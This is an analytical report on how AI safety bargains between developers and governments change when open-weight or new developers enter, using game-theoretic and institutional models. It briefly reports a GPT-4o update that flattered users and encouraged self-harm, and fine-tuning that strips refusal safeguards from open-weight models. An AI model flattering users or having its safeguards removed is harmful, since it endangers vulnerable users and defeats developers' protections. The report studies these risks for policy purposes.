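# How AI governance arrangements change when new or open-weight developers enter

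## The bargains between AI developers and governments, and who can upset them

AI governance arrangements are established promises or rules between companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence and a public authority. Some are voluntary, like the safety commitments that seven leading companies gave the White House in July 2023, and others are law, like the European Union's AI Act. Most began as compromises between a few leading companies and a government that wanted something from them and had something to offer.

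The parties that matter to bargains between AI developers and governments change over time. New companies catch up with established ones, some developers publish models that anyone can download, and other states and countries write their own rules. Any of these changes can affect what the original parties can get from one another, giving them a reason to renegotiate or abandon their agreements. Elections, sudden jumps in model capabilities and commercial interests also give them reasons, and these causes often occur together.

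### Closed models, open-weight models and what a release gives away

A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable at a given time. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers, or those of a licensed host, and customers can use the model only through a service run there. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.

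*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight release from "open source", since many open releases leave out the training data or full code needed to rebuild the model from scratch. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a paper by eighteen specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, describes openness as a spectrum that includes staged release (a few users first, more later) and structured access for particular outsiders. For a regulator, though, publishing the weights is different in kind from these intermediate options.

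Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have made it harder to find by no longer distributing it, but existing copies would have kept working.

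Users can also remove the safeguards. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs are separate from the model, so a person running it on their own computer can leave them off. Models are also trained to refuse certain requests, but fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, can remove this tendency. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers are trying to build protections that survive fine-tuning, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Several such experiments reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but one on gpt-oss did not work. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

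Finally, the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it. A company running a closed service can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts. Open weights leave no central point for doing this, and licence terms are a poor substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

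A government can ask a closed developer for a patch, a suspension or a report on misuse months after release, but with an open-weight developer nearly everything has to be done before release. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accepted this and, according to Özcan and colleagues, emphasized safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to downstream users for open-weight models.

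The evidence on how much harm follows is thinner than either camp tends to suggest. Bateman and colleagues wrote in July 2024 that they had no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have. They added that keeping a model closed gains little of the theoretical advantage if its owner barely monitors it. That judgment is two years old and covered much weaker models. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also credit open release with real benefits, since the publication of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

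Bateman and colleagues would decide individual cases by marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. The test is sensible, but even if it is applied honestly each time, more and more releases will pass as new developers enter, because once one developer has published a capable model, the next similar release adds less risk than the first.

### What each side gives and gets

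Companies let outsiders test their models before release. They also publish their findings and safety plans, and occasionally hold a model back. In return, governments offer lighter regulation, certainty about what the law requires, contracts or access to customers, and legitimacy, meaning public assurance that a responsible authority has checked the models.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shows much of this trade. Under its voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides on the basis of classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. (Some press accounts described this as 30 days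 before public release, which comes later.) In return, companies get a clause stating that nothing in the framework authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. They also get a say in which partners receive early access. Federal agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models, which introduces developers to potential customers but does not guarantee them contracts.

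The two sides negotiated over the 30 days. The original draft gave the government up to 90 days, and the companies wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the result "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called it a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases, which the companies had bargained to avoid.

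It is hard to say what moved this bargain. Officials in Washington became alarmed in April, when Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but pulled out that day, saying he did not want to weaken the American position against China. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar. Foreign competition was the public reason for the delay, but a new capability had prompted the order and people with commercial stakes had lobbied against it.

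In Europe, the bargain centres on legal certainty. Developers must comply with the AI Act, and they can choose to sign an accompanying code of practice that guides compliance. A company that signs gains a clearer idea of what the regulator will accept.

The newest American arrangement is nominally more demanding. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each firm promises technical controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside evaluator and a board committee to receive the reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and the participating companies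 will meet regularly to set the standards themselves (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

All of these exchanges depend on what outsiders do. Testing costs a company money if it delays a release, and the delay costs more if a rival can launch in the meantime. A month's early access to the signatories' models also gives the government less protection if a comparable model can appear on a download site without notice. In bargaining theory, a party's outside option is what it can get by leaving a deal or never joining it. Entrants affect these exchanges largely by changing outside options, and they can do so without speaking to either side.

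| Date | Arrangement | Form | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Voluntary | Seven companies promise security testing before release and the sharing of information about risks |
| From September 2023 | Company safety frameworks | Voluntary; each firm writes its own | A developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will then apply |
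| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Voluntary, international | Sixteen companies promise to publish such frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they cannot contain |
| August 2024; code July 2025 | EU AI Act and its code of practice | Binding law with a voluntary code | Developers of the most powerful models must test them and report serious incidents; the code is a guide to compliance |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Binding state law | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents |
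| June 2026 | US executive order | Voluntary framework | Developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary | Six firms promise internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside evaluator and a board committee |

Company frameworks appear three times in this list, first as a voluntary practice, then as a promise made in Seoul, and then as a legal duty in California. Their quality varies widely. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Mistral, the French developer, had published only a framework for moderating inputs, and that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own framework.

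### Three kinds of entrant

An entrant is a developer or jurisdiction that was not part of an arrangement when the parties made it but whose models or rules now matter to it.

A new closed developer is the easiest for a government to deal with. Musk's company xAI was not among the seven signatories of July 2023, but in May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that xAI, Google and Microsoft had agreed to submit models for security testing. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) noted that the details later disappeared from the department's website. Such a firm runs a service and has customers, so it can offer a government everything the incumbents offer. Until it agrees to do so, it can launch models while the incumbents wait for the testers.

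An open-weight developer has less to offer a government, even when it is willing to bargain, because it loses control of the model on the day of release. The usual examples are DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, and of these Mistral reportedly committed to the EU code. But an open-weight release also reaches people who have no dealings with the developer, including anyone a closed provider has turned away. Incumbents can release open weights too. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, which changed what its other promises were worth.

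When another jurisdiction starts regulating AI, developers have more rules to follow. In July 2023 the seven signatories made commitments to one government; two years later they also had to satisfy the EU and, soon after, California. The new rules are not necessarily stricter and may cover different subjects. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with testing advanced systems for unexpected behaviour.

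Entrants often belong to more than one of these groups. DeepSeek, for example, is Chinese and publishes its weights, so an American official who reacts to it may be reacting to its openness, its nationality or its low price. Showing that open weights changed a policy requires separating these reasons, which is not always possible from the record.

### Layering, drift, conversion and displacement

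Arrangements seldom collapse all at once. Political scientists studying welfare states and labour markets also had to describe slow change, and Streeck and Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) offered a typology of it. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen took four modes of change from that typology and tried to predict where each would occur. Their opening example is the British House of Lords. The Labour Party began in 1900 committed to abolishing the Lords but never did. Instead, successive governments trimmed its powers, added life peers and removed most of the hereditary ones, which made it a rather different body under the same name.

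Their prediction depends on how easily defenders of the existing arrangement can block a change (the veto) and how much room the rules leave to whoever interprets and enforces them (discretion). Defenders may be able to block a change because one of them is powerful or because the change must pass many points of approval.

| Mode | Old rules | New rules | Defenders' veto | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
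| Layering | Stay in force | Added on top or alongside | Strong | Low |
| Drift | Stay the same while their effect changes with conditions | None | Strong | High |
| Displacement | Disappear | Take their place | Weak | Low |
| Conversion | Stay, but serve a new purpose | None | Weak | High |

Where defenders of the existing rules have a strong veto, challengers cannot repeal the rules, and they cannot easily redirect them because the veto extends to how officials apply them. They can still add new arrangements alongside the old ones. European conservatives failed to dismantle public pensions but did get voluntary supplementary schemes set up beside them, hoping the balance would shift over time. Challengers can also wait, since a veto can block changes but does little to prevent the damage when nobody updates a rule as circumstances change. Where the veto is weak, challengers can replace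 precise rules and reinterpret loose ones to serve their own ends.

American testing of AI models shows layering, in which new arrangements are added to existing ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were already submitting models to a Commerce Department centre when three more companies agreed to do so in May 2026. The June order then set up a second framework, run by other agencies, without abolishing the first. Adding members is also layering, since a new signatory changes how a pledge works without changing its text. The 2023 commitments grew this way when a second group of companies joined, and again when the White House (2024) announced a further major commitment.

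*Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition of the study by Özcan and colleagues, gives an example of drift. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That May DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1, which had few constraints and by July was outscoring Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. Anthropic's rules had not changed, but they now restrained a smaller share of the available capability. The Centre admits that the comparison is loose, because general benchmarks do not measure the weapons-related abilities that worried Anthropic. The Centre also describes one company as withholding a model, but Anthropic sold access to Opus 4 and withheld only the weights.

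Conversion is harder to identify. The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Both governments kept the body and its testing role but shifted the emphasis from general safety towards standards or security. A new name is weak evidence of a new purpose, though, and what the staff now spend their time examining would be a better indication.

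The plainest example of displacement is Donald Trump's rescission of Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, which had required companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the voluntary framework came some seventeen months later. Ending the old rule took only one signature, so opponents had almost no power to veto the change. An election caused it, and there is little reason to attribute it to a new entrant.

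The two conditions, discretion over compliance and the strength of vetoes, suggest a rough forecast for AI. Voluntary pledges let each company decide what counts as compliance, so while signatories still want to defend them, the entry of new developers should mostly produce drift, in which the pledges stay the same on paper but their effects change. Statutes with precise duties and many approval points should mostly undergo layering, in which new rules are added to the existing ones. If companies respond to an entrant by openly rewriting their pledges, this framework will have missed something, and there is some risk that its users will explain away the miss by deciding afterwards that the veto must have been weak.

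The four modes also have a limit that matters more here than in the study of pensions, because they describe the form a change takes but not its cause. Mahoney and Thelen mainly wanted to explain change that grows from inside an institution, because they thought their colleagues relied too heavily on outside shocks. An entrant is, at least at first, an outside shock. They quote Avner Greif and David Laitin on why such shocks matter so much in self-enforcing arrangements, in which each party complies because complying is its best response to what the others do. If this is true of every party, none has a reason to move first, and change has to start from outside.

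## When a safety bargain holds, and why one more developer can break it

A voluntary safety pledge has little outside enforcement, so it lasts only while each signatory is better off staying in than leaving. A company that never signed can change that calculation just by competing for the same customers. Simple arithmetic with hypothetical figures shows how.

### The decision to stay

Let B be what a company gains from good standing with a government, such as lighter regulation or access to public customers. To keep that standing it pays a compliance cost, c, for testing, security and staff. It also loses some sales, L, to rivals that made no such promise. The company stays while

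B ≥ c + L

Suppose B is 10 and c is 6, in millions of dollars a year, and L starts at 2. Staying costs 8 and brings in 10, and the company does better to stay as long as L is below 4. Then a new developer launches a comparable model without waiting for any tests, and some customers stop waiting for the signatory's next model. L rises to 5. Staying now costs 11, so the company does better to leave, although the text of the pledge and the government's conduct have not changed.

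L includes only the sales a company loses by complying, so it is easy to overestimate. A customer who switches to a downloadable model because it is free, or because confidential data must stay on site, would have left anyway. An entrant can therefore take a large part of the market without ending the bargain, while a much smaller one could end it by winning the customers who are unwilling to wait for tests.

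An entrant can also lower B, because a government may offer less for early access once a similar model can be downloaded. In the example, the bargain would end if B fell from 10 to 7, even if L stayed at 2.

With L at 5, the company will stay if B rises to 11, c falls to 5, or L returns to 4. These changes require quite different policies.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way to raise B. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (claims for damages) when customers misuse their models. How much this adds to B depends on how often developers would otherwise lose such cases. Ball also acknowledges that open-weight developers often cannot monitor use or guarantee other safeguards, so the entrants that raise L most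 may not qualify for certification.

A government can lower c by sharing its tests, shortening the testing period or accepting another country's results. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that c is smaller than companies and politicians claim, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and can make development more orderly. If this is right, many companies could comply with little or no reward. But much of the research behind the argument concerns environmental regulation, where reviewers have generally found small effects on competitiveness, and AI companies face a different kind of problem if a month's delay means launching after a rival. The companies tried to get the testing period in the June 2026 executive order down to 14 days, which suggests they believe delay would hurt them, and a company will act on that belief even if it is mistaken.

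The remaining fix is to lower L by applying the same rules to the rival, so that both companies face the same delay. This is fairly easy when the rival runs a closed service and wants customers in the same country, but it does not affect weights the rival has already published.

### Promises that companies enforce on one another

In the analysis so far, each company decides alone, but a signatory may also keep its promise because it expects the others to respond if it breaks it. Economists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice period after period.

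Suppose that n equal companies share a market worth 1 in each period. If they all comply, each receives 1/n every time. A company that breaks its promise, perhaps by launching before it has finished its tests, takes the whole market once and gets nothing afterwards. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar next period. A company with a δ of 0.8 treats next period's dollar as worth 80 cents now. Complying forever is worth

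1/n + δ/n + δ²/n + … = (1/n) / (1 − δ)

while breaking the promise is worth 1. Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.50 for two companies, 0.67 for three and 0.83 for six. With more companies, each has a smaller stake in the arrangement but could win the same prize by breaking it, so each needs more patience to comply.

Now add an outsider with market share s. The signatories divide the remaining 1 − s. If a defector could win the outsider's customers along with everyone else's, the prize is still 1 and the condition becomes

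δ ≥ 1 − (1 − s)/n

With three signatories, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.77 when an outsider takes 30% of the market. A company with a δ of 0.70 would keep its promise before the outsider arrives but break it afterwards.

This depends on whether a defector can win back the outsider's customers. If it can't, the prize for defecting falls to 1 − s, by the same proportion as the reward for complying, so s cancels out and the threshold returns to 1 − 1/n. If a defector could win back half of those customers, the threshold would be 0.73.

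In each case the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the company's present share to the share it could seize. Signing up a rival therefore does not by itself lower the threshold. If three signatories and an outsider each have a quarter of the market, the signatories need a δ of at least 0.75. If the outsider signs too, the threshold is still 0.75, because each company has the same quarter and could still seize the rest, and there is now a fourth company that might break the promise. Signing up an entrant helps if it imposes the same delays on the entrant and so lowers L.

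Whether these thresholds matter in practice depends on some strong assumptions. At an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.91, which is above all of them. An outsider makes a difference only if a company is much less patient than that, perhaps because it may run out of money or because it expects some developer to gain a decisive lead and end the competition. If the company puts the chance of such an ending at 20% a year, its δ falls to about 0.73. In the example with three signatories, it would then comply if there were no outsider but defect if there were one. The length of a period also matters, because if the others can respond within a month, the defector gains for only a month before its losses begin.

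The assumption that a defector gets nothing afterwards is especially doubtful. If the defector keeps 20% of the market, the threshold for δ with three companies and no outsider rises from 0.67 to 0.83. If it returns to its original one-third share, no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain the bargain.

The other developers may not be able to punish a defector by breaking their own promises. In the two-company race game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company earns 1.0 a round if both develop safely and 2.0 if neither does. If only one skips the precautions, it earns 2.4 and its rival 0.6. Both would therefore earn more per round if their promises collapsed than if both kept them. Each unsafe round also adds to a company's own risk of a setback, which might restrain it. In a game like this, customers or a government would have to penalize the defector.

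Somebody also has to notice the breach. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) allows for this with a model in which unsafe teams face only some probability of exposure, after which nobody adopts their products. The same idea fits the repeated game. If the others catch a defector with probability q in each period, and it holds the whole market until they do, then the condition is

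δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + q)

For three companies and an even chance of detection, this gives a threshold of 0.80. That figure assumes a cheating company takes every customer at once, which would almost certainly be noticed. A quieter breach would bring in less. If it only doubled the company's share from one third to two thirds, and detection were certain, the threshold would fall to 0.50. The promise would be easier to keep both because the company would gain less by cheating and because it would always be caught.

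| Situation (three equal signatories) | Minimum δ |
|---|---|
| No outsider | 0.67 |
| Outsider with 30%, all of its customers recoverable | 0.77 |
| Outsider with 30%, half of its customers recoverable | 0.73 |
| Outsider with 30%, none of its customers recoverable | 0.67 |
| No outsider, defector later keeps 20% of the market | 0.83 |
| No outsider, even chance of detection each period | 0.80 |
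| No outsider, defector can only double its share | 0.50 |

Real signatories also differ in size. A company with a tenth of the market that could seize all of it needs a δ of 0.90 to keep to the bargain, so the smallest signatory should be the first to break away. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, since race position and the opponent's behaviour both influenced whether players took the unsafe option. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is weak, because the race was short and stylised and the analysis behind these findings was exploratory and not preregistered.

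### Power that is about to shift

In the repeated game, the companies' relative strength is fixed. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks what happens when both sides know that one of them will soon be stronger. He writes about war between states but finds the same mechanism in studies of coups and of officials who insulate a policy from their political opponents.

Two sides dividing a stream of benefits can fail to reach a settlement when one is weak but rising and the other is strong but declining. The declining side can use force now to secure a share for good, though doing so destroys part of the benefits. To prevent this, the rising side has to promise its opponent a generous share of the future benefits, but once it is strong, it will have no reason to hand them over. The declining side can see this, so it uses force while it still has the advantage, even though both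 sides would have preferred a settlement they could trust.

Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side has received what it could secure alone. In his simplest case, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the rising side's chance of winning goes up by Δ. If both sides are very patient, they fight when

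Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy 20% of the prize, this means a rise of more than 25 percentage points. The sides can settle a smaller shift by revising the terms. The bargain may therefore survive a large change that happens gradually, but an abrupt one can end it.

In AI policy, the declining side could be a government. It may have the most influence now, while only a few companies can build frontier models and all of them want something from it. If it expects comparable models to be freely downloadable in two years, it has less reason to trust what those companies say they will do then and more reason to legislate immediately. A new developer that expects to gain ground, by contrast, may put off signing until it can get better terms. How quickly entrants catch up then matters as much as how close they finally come.

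The comparison with war is weakest on whether a government can make its gains permanent. In Powell's model, the winner of a war eliminates the loser, but a legislature can repeal a statute, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order. If the stronger side can't make its advantage permanent, it gains less by acting early. A law that takes years to negotiate may also pass after the balance of power has changed.

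### Alternatives to an arrangement

A dissatisfied party's threat to leave is more credible when it has better alternatives. Lipscy (2017), in *Renegotiating the World Order*, uses this to explain why some international institutions change quickly when countries gain power and others hardly change at all. Many kinds of donor can provide development aid, so a government unhappy with the World Bank can send its money elsewhere. But managing a financial crisis requires monitoring economies worldwide, providing large sums at short notice and giving political cover for unpopular conditions, all of which favour a single institution, the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

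In the early 1980s Japan demanded more votes, staff and recognition at both the World Bank and the IMF, and threatened to withhold contributions. Lipscy finds that Japan got what it wanted much sooner at the World Bank. The comparison is useful because the country and its complaint were the same in both cases. An institution with many substitutes has to adjust or lose its importance, while one with few can keep outdated terms for decades.

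A threat to leave does not always work, even when the member carries it out. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, in the 1980s after failing to win a larger say for the countries that paid most of the budget. An American official predicted that the threat of withdrawal would speed up reform, but according to Lipscy, serious reform came only in 1999.

If this account is right, some arrangements between AI developers and governments should change faster than others when a new developer enters. A company that dislikes a voluntary testing scheme can hire a private evaluator, publish its own tests or work with another government, so the scheme has to offer attractive terms or lose members. A company that wants to sell in the European Union has no substitute for the European market, so the EU can resist pressure for longer. But a developer could still withhold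 its best model from the EU or launch it there later, if the lost sales cost less than compliance.

Kruck and Zangl (2020), in *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts*, think that scholars have relied too heavily on threats and outside options. They distinguish four strategies for changing an institution:

| Strategy | What the challenger does | Example |
|---|---|---|
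| Power bargaining | Threatens to harm or leave the institution | In 2012 China threatened to disengage from the IMF's efforts to contain the financial crisis |
| Strategic co-optation | Offers support in return for privileges | In 2008 India offered to accept nuclear safeguards in return for de facto recognition as a nuclear power |
| Rhetorical coercion | Shames defenders of the existing terms | Brazil criticised American opposition to changes in patent rules for essential drugs |
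| Principled persuasion | Argues that change would benefit everyone | The United States urged its NATO allies to raise military spending for the good of the alliance |

Kruck and Zangl expect challengers to choose threats or shaming when they want fundamental changes, and promises or persuasion when they mostly accept an institution's purpose. Arguments require some authority with the audience, which a powerful newcomer may lack. None of these strategies succeeds reliably in the studies they bring together. Japan failed to force the International Whaling Commission to lift its ban on commercial whaling, and it also failed to win a permanent seat on the UN Security Council through co-optation. But China became an observer at the Arctic Council by combining promises of support with persuasion.

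Co-optation matters most for AI because it gives an entrant a reason to join. Kruck and Zangl, in *Trading privileges for support* (2019), describe it as an exchange in which an institution gives a rising power privileges in return for its support. A government could offer a new developer official testing, a place in the group that writes the standards, or access to public-sector customers. This raises the entrant's B. It also lowers the other signatories' L if the entrant accepts the same delays as they do. The existing signatories may still object, since part of what they receive from the government is a position their competitors lack.

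Established powers can also challenge existing institutions. Kruck and Zangl point out that the United States and the EU have sought institutional changes as other countries rose, for example by demanding emissions commitments from emerging economies. Similarly, an established AI company may use a cheaper rival's arrival to ask for weaker obligations or for rules that bind the rival.

### More teams in the race

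Other models leave out governments and show how the number of competitors affects safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A higher μ makes winning depend more on capability and less on cutting safety.

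Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, they receive 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards rivals. Teams with no enmity do not mind who wins, while those with an e of 1 consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues find the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, for three states of knowledge. In one of these, nobody knows any team's capability, and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

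Their formulas give the following risks when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 6 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 50% | 71% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 72% |

The exact percentages mean little, since nobody can measure enmity or μ for real companies. Intuitively, though, they increase from left to right because a careful team is less likely to win against more competitors, so each team has more reason to cut its precautions.

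Adding teams does not always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker ones cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. So the usual claim that entry makes a race more dangerous holds only if cutting corners can make up for much of the difference in capability.

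More surprisingly, information can raise the risk in this model. If every developer's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If an entrant arrives only 0.2 behind, the leader drops to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 80%. An entrant that comes in third does not affect the risk. On this model, the runner-up's distance from the leader is the thing to watch, and an open-weight release makes the runner-up's capability very easy to measure.

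This result is in tension with the repeated game, where promises depend on companies being able to observe one another, but the two results concern different information. In the repeated game, companies need to know whether the others kept their promises, while the racing model is about knowing how capable they are. A testing body could in principle confirm that a company had followed its procedures without publishing its scores. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can interfere with building the trust that an agreement needs.

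*To regulate or not* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of developers with a simpler argument. In its model, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that ignores safety, and that team wins the race against the careful ones. If each team independently had a 10% chance of ignoring safety, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27% among three teams and 47% among six.

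In both models, the race ends when one developer wins the prize. So far, AI companies have kept releasing new systems and the leader has often changed, which gives them more chances to reward and punish one another than a single race allows. On the other hand, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If any developer with a capable enough system could cause one, new entrants would add a danger that the model's formulas leave out.

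### A release that changes the best rules

Even if every company keeps its promises, a new model can make the existing rules a poor choice. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) studies this using records of about 80,000 simulated games that 13 language models played against one another. The games come from a benchmark of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion that Shapira and others published in 2024, originally to compare how language models behave in such settings.

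Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to act for them. A regulator sets the rules, such as whether the two sides know each other's circumstances, whether they can exchange messages and how many rounds they have. Shapira and colleagues work out which models Alice and Bob would choose in equilibrium under each set of rules. The regulator then picks the rules that give the fairest or most efficient outcome. The researchers then add another model to the available choices and repeat the calculation.

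In one bargaining example, Alice uses Llama 3.3 and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Alice receives 0.49 and Bob 0.50, with a perfect fairness score of 1. Alice then releases Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would use the new model, raising her payoff to 0.51 but lowering Bob's to 0.40 and fairness to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which each side knows how costly delay is to the other, and fairness is then 0.990. Neither player uses Gemini 1.5 Pro under the new rules, but Alice's payoff still rises from its original level to 0.52 and Bob's falls to 0.46.

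The new model affected the outcome because Alice could have used it. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. After the release, both players do better under the new rules than they would have under the old ones, so the regulator did not make a mistake by changing them. But Bob is still worse off than he was before the release.

The researchers repeated this for every combination of the 13 models, making 53,079 comparisons for each type of game and each regulatory goal. After 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's earlier rules were no longer the best available. That rate is high, but it includes cases where the new best rules were only slightly better. In the bargaining example, keeping the old rules would have left the fairness score only 0.014 below the best available. Changing real rules is slow and expensive, so a sensible regulator would often leave slightly outdated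 ones alone.

The comparisons also cover arbitrary sets of models, some with only two or three, and do not follow the order in which companies released them. All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, and none is Chinese. The regulator in this study supervises bargains between people who use AI, whereas a safety arrangement concerns the companies that build it. The 43% to 53% range is therefore a poor forecast of how often a government will need to revise a safety pledge. It better supports the narrower point that a release can change which rules are best even if nobody adopts the new model.

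When Shapira and colleagues let the regulator remove one model from the menu as well as choose the rules, the Poisoned Apple pattern became more common. Its share rose from 25.0% to 40.6% of the bargaining cases in which the regulator was aiming for fairness and a release helped one player and hurt the other. The regulator had more combinations of rules and bans to choose from, so its best choice before a release could differ more from its best choice afterwards. The effect eventually declined when the regulator could remove many models. A government that can keep only a few models out of its market may therefore be more vulnerable to this pattern than one that can keep out many, particularly if the models it cannot keep out are already on people's own computers.

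## How quickly entrants close the gap, and how much business they take

A new developer can weaken a safety bargain by taking sales from its signatories or by making early access to their models worth less to a government. The second effect depends on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers have measured the lag fairly well, but the data on customers are much poorer, and people often read too much into them.

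### Counting the months

To calculate a lag, a researcher takes an open-weight model's score on some test, finds the first closed model that scored at least as well, and counts the months between the two releases. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult benchmarks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June 2026, scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. (Zhipu calls itself Z.ai outside China.)

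By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. A lag measures how long ago the frontier passed a given level, and the follower may need more or less time than that to reach today's frontier. When a closed developer makes a sudden jump, the gap in points widens at once, but the gap in months grows only as time passes without a follower matching the new level.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares open-weight and closed models using its own Capabilities Index, which also combines many tests into one score. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. The change between the two estimates is too small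 to call a trend.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures only hacking ability. It gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. Some of the tasks are suited to people with ten or more years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

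UK AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. In the exercise it describes most fully, The Last Ones, a model must carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The published range of four to seven months comes from this comparison. UK AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

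UK AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model can fail either from a lack of hacking skill or from losing track of a long task. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter than measured.

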